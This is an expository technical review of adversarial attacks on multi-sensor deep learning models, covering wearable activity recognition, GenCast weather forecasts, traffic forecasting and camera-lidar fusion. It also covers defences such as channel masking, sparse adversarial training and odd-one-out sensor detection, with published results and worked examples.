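*Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* (Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, 2022) describes attacks on a recurrent neural network that classifies ten-second windows of sensor data into 12 activities, such as walking, cycling and lying down. The data came from ten people who wore devices on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. The researchers trained the network on data from eight of them and attacked it on data from the other two.

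The attacker controlled only the ankle device, which supplies nine of more than 20 channels. They had a copy of the classifier and could read the ankle device's signals, but could not see the chest and wrist signals during the attack. The attacker trained a second neural network to turn the true ankle signals into false ones that would make the classifier output a chosen activity. The paper lists a setting of ε = 0.3 for this network but does not explain whether this setting limits the size of the changes.

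The attack's success depended on how well the attacker understood the other two devices. In the most favourable case, the attacker trained the second network on real recordings from all three devices. Every attempt to make raising the arms look like bending the knees then succeeded. Making jogging look like running was among the hardest tasks, but more than half of the attempts succeeded even for the hardest pair of activities.

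In the other cases, the attacker had to estimate the chest and wrist signals from the ankle signals, using a model trained on data from five or three other people. The attack succeeded less often as these estimates became less accurate. With only three people's data, the attacker could still often make raising the arms look like walking, but mostly failed to make it look like jogging or jumping.

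Kurniawan and colleagues explain this difference by measuring how much each channel contributed to the classifier's output. For walking, the false ankle signals were enough to determine the result. The other two activities required a particular combination of ankle, chest and wrist signals, so a poor estimate of the chest and wrist signals made the attack fail.

The ankle was also a favourable target, because classifiers trained on the ankle device alone gave better results than those trained on any other single device. Attacks on the chest or wrist might have been less successful, but the researchers did not test them.

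### Tiny changes to weather data

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, a Google weather model. GenCast receives the two most recent states of the atmosphere on a global grid. At the resolution used in the attack, each state has 65,160 grid points and more than 5 million values. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and changed the states two days before the target time.

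The researchers chose 100 populated places at random and tried to create false forecasts of extreme wind, heat and rain there. They limited the changes to 0.25 per cent of the standard deviation of the *background error*, which is the difference between a short-range forecast and the state that forecasters later estimate from new observations. At this limit, the attack raised the forecast wind speed by an average of 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 degrees Celsius and the rainfall over 12 hours by 221 millimetres. On average, changes of about 0.08 per cent for wind and heat and less than 0.05 per cent for rain were enough to produce an extreme forecast.

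The attack could also hide real events. In a test on data from 2005, it moved the forecast path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. In another, it removed the heavy rain of Cyclone Amphan from the forecast for the target region.

In Imgrund and colleagues' experiment, the attack makes tiny changes to values across the whole globe, so it is closer to attacks that slightly change every input than to an attack on a few sensors. They describe it as changing less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, but that percentage seems to be a noise level converted into a share of the data.

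A rough calculation shows how such tiny changes can matter. Suppose that 10 million inputs affect a forecast equally and that their ordinary errors are independent. These errors mostly cancel, so their combined effect is only about 3,200 times that of a single error (the square root of 10 million). An attacker can make every change push the forecast in the same direction, so the combined effect is 10 million times that of a single change. Even if each change were 400 times smaller than an ordinary error, the changes together would have about eight times the effect of the ordinary errors. Real weather errors are not independent and the inputs are not equally important, so this illustrates only the principle.

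Two other studies examine attacks on AI weather forecasts. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, found that small changes to the starting conditions could steer a forecast towards a chosen target. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes an attack on the predicted tracks of tropical cyclones. Separate software finds these tracks in the forecast, so the attack uses a neural network to imitate that software and supply gradients. The attack also has to avoid producing zigzag tracks, which a forecaster would easily notice.

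### What the simulations leave out

Most of these experiments give the attacker access to the model. This is realistic for weather forecasting, because developers have published most of the leading models. A city's traffic model may be secret, but secrecy offers only partial protection. When Liu, Liu and Jiang designed their attack using a substitute model, it still raised Graph WaveNet's error from 1.98 to 4.56.

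The traffic attacks also let the attacker falsify the same reading in several different ways, which would not work in real time. Liu, Liu and Jiang compute a separate set of false readings for each forecast, covering the preceding hour. With one reading every five minutes, the speed from 8:00 is used in 12 successive forecasts, and the simulated attacker can give it a different value each time. A real detector reports that speed once, so a real attacker would have to find one value that works for all 12 forecasts. The attack on the ankle device is more realistic in this respect, because it is defined to compute each false reading using only readings up to that moment.

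The experiments also largely omit plausibility checks. A speed that is wrong by half the full range might stand out from those at neighbouring detectors, and a simple rule could reject it. Changes of up to 15 kilometres per hour would be harder to notice. Kurniawan and colleagues found that their false ankle signals did not resemble those of the activity they imitated. They suggest looking for contradictions between devices but did not test this. Imgrund and colleagues studied detection and found that it succeeded less than 3.1 per cent of the time, even under theoretically ideal conditions. An attacker who knows about a fault detector can also design readings to evade it.

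None of the experiments shows that someone could produce the required readings in practice. This matters less if the attacker controls a device's software or network connection, since they can then send any readings they like. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun suggest that an attacker could also influence a road detector by driving past it, but a few cars may not produce the exact sequence of speeds that the attack needs. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* describes one suspected case of physical tampering, in which French authorities investigated temperature sensors at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport after unusual spikes coincided with profitable bets on the weather.

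The attack experiment on GenCast left out *data assimilation*, in which forecasters combine observations from many sources with an earlier forecast to estimate the state of the atmosphere. Imgrund and colleagues changed this estimate directly instead of changing the observations. They argue that the changes are small enough for someone to make by controlling one of about 100 satellites, which on average contributes more than 1 per cent of the total observation error. But they did not test whether false data from one satellite could produce the required pattern after assimilation.

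## Training with masked channels

Channel masking, also called sensor dropout, blanks random channels during training. It requires no attack algorithm and adds almost no computation. In most published tests it makes models much more robust to sensors that send no data, but it helps less with sensors that report false values.

### The algorithm

Each training example is a table of T time steps and C channels with a known correct answer. For each one, the algorithm does the following:

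1. It selects channels at random, each with probability p, the masking rate.
2. If it has selected every channel, it draws again, because an empty table teaches the model nothing.
3. It replaces all readings in the selected channels with a fixed value, usually zero, which is the channel's average after standardisation.
4. It compares the model's output for the masked table with the correct answer for the original, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

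The algorithm draws a new mask every time an example comes up, so the model meets the same recording with many combinations of channels. After training, the model uses every channel that works. (Random ablation, which some certified defences use, also blanks inputs at random, but it continues to do so when the model makes predictions.)

If each of the wrist device's six channels is masked independently with probability p = 0.2, about 26 per cent of training examples keep every channel, 39 per cent lose one, 25 per cent lose two and 10 per cent lose three or more. At the same rate, a typical example from the freeway network would lose about 172 of its 862 detectors, so a model of that network would almost never train on complete data.

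### Two identical sensors

Suppose two sensors both measure a quantity x exactly, and a linear model estimates x as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the average of x² is 1, the model's mean squared error with both sensors working is (1 − w₁ − w₂)². This is zero whenever the weights sum to 1, so in ordinary training, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same error as weights of 1 and 0. But with weights of 1 and 0, the model's output drops to zero if the first sensor fails and reads zero.

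Masking changes the mean squared error to

(1 − p)(1 − w₁ − w₂)² − 2p(1 − p)w₁w₂ + p.

The middle term makes the error smaller when the product w₁w₂ is large. Among weights with a given sum, the product is largest when the two are equal, so masking spreads the weight evenly. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the optimum:

w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 − p).

The formula includes cases where both channels are blank. The output is then zero whatever the weights are, so excluding these cases gives the same optimum.

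At p = 0.2, each weight is 0.556. If one sensor goes silent, the model still outputs 0.556x. When both sensors work, it outputs 1.111x, which is 11 per cent too high. The ideal weight would be 0.5 with two working sensors and 1 with one, so a single fixed weight has to be a compromise. At p = 0.5, each weight is 0.667, and the output with both sensors working is 33 per cent too high.

Suppose one sensor reports x + b instead of sending no reading. The estimate shifts by 0.556b, slightly more than the 0.5b of a plain average. Masking prevents the model from relying entirely on one sensor, but does not teach it to recognise a false reading. For the five thermometers in the first section, the same calculation gives each a weight of 1/(5 − 4p), or 0.238 at p = 0.2. If the model measures temperatures from their usual average, one thermometer that reads 20 degrees too high shifts the estimate by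 4.8 degrees, compared with 4 for the mean and almost nothing for the median.

A neural network is more flexible than this linear model. It can learn that a channel whose value stays constant for a whole window is probably missing, and rely more on the others. But ordinary masking doesn't train it on channels that are badly wrong, because every masked channel contains the same harmless average.

### Early experiments

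In *ModDrop*, Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) trained a network to recognise 20 Italian hand gestures from video of each hand, the positions of the body's joints, and sound. They first trained a separate part of the network for each source of data, then trained the parts together while masking each entire source with a probability of 10 per cent. The table shows the percentage of short recordings that the network classified correctly.

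| Condition | Without channel masking | With channel masking |
|---|---|---|
| Every source working | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Video of both hands missing | 53.1 | 73.3 |
| Joint positions missing | 38.4 | 92.8 |
| Sound missing | 84.1 | 92.6 |
| Noise in the joint positions | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| Noise in the sound | 94.8 | 95.0 |

Masking greatly reduced the damage from missing sources without lowering accuracy on clean data, but it made little difference when sources were noisy. The noise test was weak, however, because it used pepper noise, which blanks individual values at random. Both networks had already trained with 20 per cent of their individual inputs blanked, so masking had little room to improve accuracy.

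Neverova and colleagues also derived a formula for a simple one-layer network, in which masking adds a term like the w₁w₂ term above. The term pushes the weights of positively correlated channels towards the same sign, and averages out to about zero for independent channels. This agrees with the proofs about redundancy, since training cannot make one sensor stand in for another if their readings are unrelated.

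In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) applied masking to a network that drives a car in a racing simulator. The network used a camera, a laser scanner, and physical measurements such as speed and position. The algorithm chose which of these three sources to keep by picking one of the seven non-empty combinations with equal probability, rather than masking each source separately. Each source was therefore missing in three sevenths of cases (43 per cent).

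The algorithm also multiplied the remaining features by the total number of features divided by the number that survived. The camera supplied 87.9 per cent of the features, so losing it multiplied the others by about eight. In the two-sensor example, rescaling doubles the working sensor's reading when the other is missing. Weights of 0.5 then give the right answer in every case, and the 11 per cent error disappears. But rescaling requires identifying which sensor is missing.

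When Liu and colleagues added noise to the sensors, the masked network's driving score fell by 9.8 per cent, while a comparison system's fell by 51.7 per cent. Masking may not explain all of this difference, because the comparison system was three single-sensor networks and a controller that chose between them. A fairer comparison used the same combined network with and without masking. The unmasked version drove poorly when it lost some sensors. The masked version did much better, though its final score with all sensors was slightly lower.

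A driving system can also jerk when a sensor suddenly fails, because each combination of sensors may lead to a different steering command. Liu and colleagues added a penalty for these differences. With one of their two learning algorithms, masking alone reduced the variance of the steering commands from 0.118 to 0.082, and adding the penalty reduced it to 0.014.

### Which channels to mask

Researchers have not settled on a masking rate. *ModDrop* used 10 per cent, and so did *Interpretable self-supervised transformers for resting-state EEG analysis in Alzheimer's disease*, which masked about two of 19 channels. (EEG, or electroencephalography, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.) In the satellite study described below, the best rates ranged from 25 to 60 per cent. The choice depends on the application, probably because, as in the two-sensor example, a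 higher rate improves the output when a sensor is missing but makes it worse when all the sensors work.

Masking channels independently poorly imitates failures with a common cause. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (2026) describes a surgical-robot force sensor with eight channels on four optical fibres. A broken fibre disables two channels, so the training masks these pairs as well as single channels. If each channel were masked independently with probability 0.2, both channels of a given pair would be missing in only 4 per cent of examples.

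Movement tends to disturb neighbouring EEG electrodes, so *ZUNA1.1* (2026) trains an EEG model on a mixture of masking patterns, from scattered gaps to clusters in space and time. *Prototype-based sleep micro-structure learning* trains a model on sleep recordings and masks the most informative channels more often, because the network may otherwise rely on whichever channel reduces the loss fastest and neglect the rest.

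*HeteroWear* (Mohammadpour and Shaeri, 2026) masks body sensors at three levels. It drops each type of sensor with a probability of 25 per cent, each body location with 25 per cent, and each remaining channel with 20 per cent. A given channel therefore has a 45 per cent chance of remaining (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.8). If no sensor remains, the algorithm restores one at random.

When Mohammadpour and Shaeri removed half of the channels, the masked model kept 73.8 per cent of its activity-recognition score, while the same network without masking kept 64.1 per cent. The unmasked network also lacked the general pretraining on eight datasets, so the difference may not be due to masking alone. However, they report that tests removing individual parts of the method pointed to masking as the main source of robustness. With every channel present, the masked model also had the higher average score, 0.724 against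 0.688.

### Missing values and missing information

The value used to fill gaps during training should match the one the finished system inserts when a sensor fails. A model that has learned to ignore zeros may fail if the software repeats the last valid reading instead. Brandt and colleagues found that the masked transformer in MuViS-C performed much better when the system replaced the faulty channel with its average from training.

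A masked channel can also leak into the others through calculations done before masking. Many EEG systems subtract the average of all electrodes from each one. If the software computes this average before masking, every remaining channel still contains a trace of the masked ones. *Automated detection of interictal epileptiform discharges with few electroencephalographic channels* describes a network that has to detect signs of epilepsy with few electrodes, and avoids the leak by averaging only the electrodes that remain.

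A zero is ambiguous because it can mean a missing sensor or an average reading. One solution is to give the model the mask as an extra input. The surgical force sensor does this, as does *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (2026). Another is to leave the missing sensor out of the calculation. HeteroWear turns each sensor's data into a separate list of features, and its attention layers combine however many lists are available, so it needs no fill value.

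Both solutions work when the system detects that a sensor is missing, for example because its battery is flat, but they don't help with a sensor that sends plausible false readings unless a fault detector flags it.

### The cost when every sensor works

In *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation*, Mena, Arenas and Dengel (2024) found that masking can lower accuracy. They tested it on identifying crops, estimating the moisture in vegetation, and estimating fine-particle pollution in Chinese cities. The first two tasks used satellite images and other data, and the third used weather data. The table shows accuracy with every sensor available. The crop score is F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The other two scores are R², the share of variation that the model explains. A perfect model scores 1 on both measures.

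| Task | Ordinary training | Masking at the best rate | Masking a random combination | Separate models, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop type | 0.648 | 0.598 | 0.611 | 0.605 |
| Vegetation moisture | 0.714 | 0.655 | 0.545 | 0.313 |
| Fine-particle pollution | 0.917 | 0.525 | 0.496 | 0.308 |

On the pollution data, with no sensors missing, the ordinary model left 8.3 per cent of the variation unexplained, while the model trained with masked channels left 47.5 per cent. The masked model's typical error was therefore about 2.4 times as large. Losing a sensor would have to increase the ordinary model's error by more than that factor to make it less accurate than the masked model with complete data.

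Mena and colleagues measured robustness as each model's error with missing sensors relative to its error with all sensors. By this measure, masking always beat ordinary training, and averaging separate models for each sensor was usually better still. But the separate models were also among the least accurate with complete data, and a larger initial error makes the same increase look smaller. Mena and colleagues report that accuracy with missing sensors followed the same pattern, which suggests that the benefit of masking did not come only from this effect.

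They suspect that masking reduced clean accuracy because too few of the training examples had complete data. The type of task may also matter. In the two-sensor example, an output that is 11 per cent too high is an error for a model that estimates a quantity, but it would not change the decision of a classifier that uses only the output's sign. This explanation would fit the small drop in clean accuracy for crops and the lack of any drop in *ModDrop*, although no experiment here tested it.

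### Does masking protect against noise?

In the single-author preprint *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (June 2026), Kurosawa claims that masking also makes a model robust to noise absent from its training data. Kurosawa trained models to detect events in three kinds of data: ground movements from a Japanese seismic network, signals from an optical fibre in a Utah borehole, and vibrations from industrial machinery. Each example had eight channels and 256 time steps.

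The main network, CEPHALON, has eight parallel branches and three parallel output stages. Kurosawa compared it with two simpler convolutional networks, which slide filters along the recording, and a small transformer. Kurosawa trained all four with a masking rate of 20 per cent, always keeping at least one channel, and also trained CEPHALON without masking.

The results below are AUC values. AUC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen event a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. At 0 decibels (dB) the added noise is as powerful as the signal, at −2.5 dB it is about 1.8 times as powerful, and at −5 dB it is about 3.2 times as powerful.

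| Network | 4 of 8 channels silent | 7 of 8 channels silent | Noise, 0 dB | Noise, −2.5 dB | Noise, −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON with masking | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.899 |
| CEPHALON without masking | 0.741 | 0.543 | 0.808 | – | 0.603 |
| Plain convolutional network with masking | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.93 | 0.572 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional network with masking | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.82 | 0.532 | 0.502 |
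| Transformer with masking | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.89 | 0.805 | 0.698 |

Masking raised CEPHALON's score with four silent channels from 0.741 to 0.982 and did not lower its clean score. It helped little with seven silent channels, perhaps because fewer than one in 10,000 training examples has that many channels blanked. The simpler networks did at least as well as CEPHALON in most of these tests, so its parallel design gave no advantage there. Kurosawa did not report results for the simpler networks without masking, so it is unclear how much of their robustness comes from masking.

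The evidence on noise is weaker. Kurosawa argues that masking is the main cause of CEPHALON's robustness because removing it lowered the score at −5 dB by 0.30, while switching off all but one branch and one output stage lowered it by only 0.05. But the two convolutional networks were trained with the same masking, and their scores still fell to 0.572 and 0.532 at −2.5 dB, close to guessing. Masking alone therefore can't explain CEPHALON's result, though it may be necessary for it.

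The design of the network seems to matter at least as much as the masking. At −5 dB, the gap between CEPHALON and the plain convolutional network is 0.39, larger than the effect of removing the masking. Kurosawa acknowledges that the training probably interacts with the first part of CEPHALON, which combines the channels before the branches and stays in place when branches are switched off. CEPHALON's training also differed slightly from that of the other networks because it included randomly disabling branches and output stages, which the others do not have.

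Masking could help against noise by spreading a model's reliance over more channels. If eight channels carry the same signal with independent noise, averaging them cuts the noise power to an eighth. But the convolutional networks could have benefited in the same way, so this does not explain why they failed. The noise also affected all eight channels, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when only a few sensors are badly corrupted.

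Some results are based on little data. The borehole test had only 150 examples, and CEPHALON's score on it rose from 0.893 to 0.907 when the noise increased from −5 to −10 dB. More noise cannot really help, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

### Training on false readings

Training with masked channels can still help somewhat when a sensor reports false data. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested a camera-based robot controller trained with a black image in place of a real one in 20 per cent of examples. This training raised the robot's success rate from 2.7 to 53.0 per cent when the camera that views the whole scene froze on an old image, but only from 0 to 30.0 per cent when the wrist camera froze. A frozen image looks normal, so the controller may continue to rely on it.

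A more direct remedy is to include false readings in the training. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025), in *From Faults to Features*, did this for a model that estimates a racing car's sideways speed from 11 other signals. They divided each batch of recordings into three parts and corrupted random stretches of the data in a different way in each part:

- *Mean masking* replaced the readings with the channel's average.
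- *Bias masking* added a constant offset of up to three standard deviations in either direction.
- *Noise masking* added random noise with the same variance as the channel.

A transformer then learned to reconstruct the original readings. The corruption covered about 10 per cent of the data, in stretches that averaged 20 time steps, a full one-second window. After this pretraining, the researchers froze the transformer and trained a small network to estimate the sideways speed from its features.

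The tests used a familiar track and an unfamiliar one, with one faulty channel at a time. Pretraining with mean masking alone gave the best results when a channel reported its average. But when a channel had an offset on the unfamiliar track, that model did worse than one with no pretraining. The model trained on all three kinds of corruption handled offsets best. It also performed well when a channel reported twice its true value, a fault that was not in its training. In tests of each combination, bias masking helped most with both faults.

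This agrees with the two-sensor example, where training with masked channels gave no protection against an offset. A linear model would also gain little from training with offsets, because its fixed weights always pass a fixed share of any offset to the output. A neural network can learn to compare a channel with the others and discount it when they disagree, provided the others contain enough information.

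Brandt and colleagues also used the method in a modified Lexus that drove itself around a test area. The steering controller used the model's estimate of the sideslip angle, which is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. The researchers then corrupted the signals from one wheel-speed sensor at a time. With a model that had no pretraining, the safety driver had to take over within seconds on the first attempt, and the car crossed the virtual track limits on the second. With the pretrained model, the car stayed on a stable path. When they corrupted the forward-speed signal instead, the car became unstable even with the pretrained model.

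The comparison model had never trained on faults, so the driving test does not show whether ordinary masking would have been enough. Replacing the wheel speed with its average barely affected even that model, but the offset and noise made it perform worse. The benefit may also be specific to such data, since similar pretraining in MuViS-C made heart-rate estimates with a faulty sensor much worse.

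Natural faults are a harder test than artificial ones. *Robust learning from corrupted EEG with dynamic spatial filtering* (2021) combined training on corrupted channels with an attention layer that reweights the electrodes for each recording. The method outperformed standard data-cleaning methods on two large datasets with simulated corruption and on a smaller set of mobile recordings with strong natural corruption.

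## Adversarial training and fusion of several sensors

Channel masking mainly prepares a model for sensors that send no data. Adversarial training can prepare it for harmful false readings, but the training attack has to resemble the real one. In MuViS-C, training against small changes to every reading barely helped when a channel was faulty. To protect a model against false readings from a few sensors, a designer needs to train it on attacks that falsify a few sensors.

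### The sparse training objective

When the attacker may change at most k inputs, adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average of

max L(f_θ(X + Δ), y) over all Δ with ‖Δ‖₀ ≤ k.

Searching for the worst k inputs makes each attack slow. It also makes training harder, because a tiny change in the model can make a completely different set of inputs the worst one.

Suppose a linear model has two sensors with weights 0.51 and 0.49, and an attacker can change one reading by up to 10. The largest shift in the output is 10 times the larger weight. The attacker picks the first sensor, so training lowers only the first weight. Once that weight falls below 0.49, the attacker switches to the second sensor, and training lowers only the second weight. The gradient of the largest shift with respect to the two weights jumps from (10, 0) to (0, 10). If the attacker could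 instead change both readings by up to 0.1, the gradient would stay at (0.1, 0.1).

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) proves an upper limit on how abruptly this gradient can change. The limit grows with the distance between the worst attacks on two nearly identical models. On CIFAR-10 photographs, two attacks that each change 120 pixels can be up to about 27 apart in Euclidean distance, while two attacks that change every colour value by at most 8/255 can be at most about 3.5 apart. In experiments, the loss surface was rougher for sparse attacks than for three other kinds of attack, even when the sparse attack could change only one pixel.

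### Fast training and sudden collapse

Zhong and colleagues took more than five hours to train a small network on CIFAR-10 against 20 steps of Sparse-PGD. Training with a single step is faster, but the resulting network had a robust accuracy of 0.0 per cent under Sparse-AutoAttack with a budget of 20 pixels, compared with 36.2 per cent for the network trained with 20 steps.

The one-step network had adapted to the weak attack used in training, a failure known as *catastrophic overfitting*. In one test, such a network correctly classified 77.5 per cent of unaltered images and 90.4 per cent of images altered by the one-step attack. It seems to have learned to recognise the training attack rather than to resist sparse attacks in general.

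When the training attack makes small changes to every input, this collapse happens because the changes are the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues tested whether the same was true of sparse attacks by shrinking the one-step changes to various fractions of their size. Accuracy never fell below 69.1 per cent, so size was not the main problem. The one-step attack changed the wrong pixels, and remedies that adjust only the size of the changes did not fix this.

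Two other remedies make the loss surface smoother. A *soft label* replaces a certain answer, such as "cat" with probability 1, with a less certain one, such as "cat" with probability 0.9 and the rest divided among the other classes. A *trade-off loss* combines the loss on the original input with the loss under attack:

(1 − α) · L(f(X), y) + α · max L(f(X + Δ), y).

A smaller α makes the surface smoother but gives less weight to robustness. The table shows robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack for networks trained with one-step attacks.

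| Addition to one-step training | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6 |
| Soft labels from the network's earlier predictions | 29.3 |
| Trade-off loss with soft labels from its predictions on clean images | 31.0 |
| All of the above, plus random noise in the training images | 63.0 |

Soft labels made the larger difference, and the trade-off loss alone did not prevent the collapse. With all the additions, training took 50 minutes. Training with 20 steps and the same additions took 5 hours 22 minutes and raised robust accuracy only to 65.5 per cent.

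But the fast method lowers clean accuracy, classifying only 82.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly. A network trained more slowly reached 89.8 per cent on unaltered images and 61.7 per cent under attack, so the fast method's main advantage is speed. The slower training used 20 steps, the trade-off loss and soft labels from the network's predictions on clean images, but not the other additions. These experiments also altered scattered pixels. Zhong and colleagues leave attacks on whole columns, which are equivalent to whole sensor channels, to future work.

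### Training a traffic model

In *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023) train a traffic forecasting model against an attack that can falsify a limited number of detectors in a road network, changing each of their readings by up to half the range of the data.

They found that attacking more detectors during training made the model less robust, contrary to what they expected. Training was unstable when the attack falsified a random 80 per cent of the detectors and much steadier with 10 per cent. They attribute this to overfitting. Another possible reason is that the model has few accurate speeds to learn from when 80 per cent of the detectors report false ones.

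A model whose training attacks always targeted the best-connected detectors was less robust than one whose training attacks targeted a new random selection each time. Training with attacks on the same few detectors apparently leaves the others unprotected.

The full method, *reinforced dynamic adversarial training*, uses a second neural network to choose which detectors to attack, one at a time. This network is trained by reinforcement learning and receives a reward when its choice does more damage than a simpler selection method's. The reward is relative because the damage shrinks as the forecasting model improves, even if the choices are good. Training also pushes the forecasting model to keep its forecasts under attack close to those its previous version made from clean data, so that it can still handle attacks on detectors chosen earlier.

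The next table shows the average error of Graph WaveNet on the San Francisco Bay Area data. The attacker in these tests controls 20 per cent of the detectors, twice as many as in training.

| Training | No attack | Attack on random detectors | Attack on detectors chosen by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.78 | 6.42 | 7.82 |
| Adversarial, random detectors | 1.89 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
| Adversarial, detectors chosen by gradients | 1.94 | 2.19 | 2.23 |
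| Adversarial, detectors chosen by the second network | 1.80 | 2.02 | 2.09 |

The last column uses the gradient-based selection from the 2022 attack by Liu, Liu and Jiang. Adversarial training clearly works against it, but most of the benefit comes from simple training on random detectors, which reduces the error from 7.82 to 2.20. The second network lowers it by only another 0.10, which could be due to chance given the standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.07 over five runs.

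Traffic networks may suit adversarial training because they have hundreds of similar detectors, and neighbouring detectors tend to record slowdowns together. A car that combines one camera with one lidar has far less of this redundancy.

### Balancing two sources

With only two or three sensors, the attacker's choice is no longer hard to search, since training can attack each sensor in turn. The difficulty is deciding how much the model should rely on each one. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, show this with a linear model of the form

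y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃.

Suppose a camera measures z₁ and z₃, and a lidar measures z₂ and z₃. The model can give the camera's copy of z₃ the weight g₁ and the lidar's copy the weight g₂. It makes no error on clean data as long as g₁ + g₂ = β₃, so clean data give no reason to prefer one split over another.

The division matters when one sensor becomes noisy. If independent noise with variance 1 is added to each camera measurement, the mean squared error is β₁² + g₁². If it is added to the lidar measurements instead, the error is β₂² + g₂². The table shows the results for β₁ = 1, β₂ = 2 and β₃ = 3.

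| Weight on the camera's copy, g₁ | Weight on the lidar's copy, g₂ | Error with a noisy camera | Error with a noisy lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 13 |

Training with noise on both sensors at once minimises the sum of the two errors and gives each sensor a weight of 1.5 for z₃. With these weights, the worst error from a single noisy sensor is 6.25. Kim and Ghosh instead minimise the larger of the two errors, which gives the lidar a weight of 1 and the other sensor a weight of 2, and lowers the worst error to 5. The model should rely less on the lidar for z₃ because only the lidar measures z₂, the more important quantity. For the same reason, no split of the weights can bring the error with a noisy lidar below 4.

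For a general model with several sources, the objective is to minimise

maxᵢ L(f(x₁, …, xᵢ + eᵢ, …, xₙ), y),

where eᵢ is the noise added to source i. Kim and Ghosh give two training algorithms for neural networks, and both alternate between clean and noisy batches to preserve accuracy on clean data. One adds noise to each source separately and updates the network using the source that causes the largest loss. The other saves computation by adding noise to a different source each time, in rotation. Kim and Ghosh report that both methods made a camera-lidar object detector robust to noise in one source without harming its performance on clean data. Their experiments used random noise, however, not attacks.

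### When training on one sensor weakens another

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked camera-lidar detectors that find cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They compared early fusion, middle fusion (which they call late fusion) and single-sensor detectors. The attacks either changed every pixel slightly or moved every lidar point a short distance. A second version of each attack changed only the data around cars.

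On clean data from the self-driving car company Waymo, early fusion had a detection score of 0.361 and middle fusion 0.350, where 1 is perfect. The camera alone scored 0.322 and the lidar alone 0.238. The fusion models also generally did better than a single-sensor model when an attacker altered that model's sensor. Early fusion was much more robust than middle fusion to attacks on the whole image, but the two were almost equally robust to the other attacks.

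Adversarial training on one sensor produced poor results. Training against attacks on the whole image lowered early fusion's score on clean data from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the model less robust to most image attacks and much less robust to lidar attacks. Training against lidar attacks helped against attacks on the whole lidar input, but it usually made the model less robust to image attacks.

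Kim and Ghosh's linear example suggests one reason for this effect. If training adds noise only to the camera, it is best to put all the weight for z₃ on the lidar. The error with a noisy camera then falls to 1, but the error with a noisy lidar rises to 13. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their networks shifted their reliance in this way. The loss of clean accuracy must also explain part of the result, because an attack can't lower a detector's score by much when it is only 0.200 without one. On a second dataset, KITTI, the clean score fell much less, from 0.478 to 0.411, and Wang and colleagues describe the results on the two datasets as highly consistent.

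The adversarial training also used a one-step attack, which can be too weak. But the same procedure made a camera-only detector more robust to moderate image attacks, so a weak training attack is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Training against attacks on both sensors together avoided some of these problems. It made early fusion slightly more robust to attacks on the whole image or the whole lidar input, but every jointly trained model was less robust than the original model to lidar attacks around cars. Restricting the training attacks to the areas around cars almost always worked better than attacking the whole input, even when the test attack covered the whole input. As in the traffic experiments, a stronger training attack did not necessarily produce a more robust model.

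### Finding the inconsistent sensor

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, reached a less favourable conclusion about fusion. They tested three-input models on recognising kitchen activities, detecting objects on roads and judging the sentiment of film reviews, with the attacker altering only one input in each test. On the two harder tasks, kitchen activities and object detection, the three-input models did not do significantly better than single-input models under the same attack.

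A model that recognised the verb in a kitchen activity, such as "cut" or "wash", was right 59 per cent of the time on clean data. An attack on the video, the motion data or the sound reduced this to 0.2 per cent or less. Averaging the outputs of three separate models did not help, because one extreme output can dominate an average.

The results may differ from Wang and colleagues' because the attacks differed in strength. For object detection, Yang, Lin and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 256. Wang and colleagues trained their models on changes of up to 2 levels and found that every model did very badly under the strongest attacks on the whole image. Fusion may therefore help only against weak attacks. The models also differed in design, since those of Yang, Lin and colleagues combined the sensors later than early fusion does.

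Their defence adds an *odd-one-out network*, which compares the features from all the inputs. With three inputs it outputs four probabilities, one for each input being false and one for all of them being truthful. Four small fusion networks then work in parallel. Three of them each leave out a different input, and the fourth uses everything. The final result is

z = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄,

where e₁ is the output of the fusion network that ignores input 1, and o₁ is the estimated probability that input 1 is false. If the odd-one-out network is 90 per cent sure that the camera is false, 90 per cent of the weight goes to the fusion network that ignores the camera.

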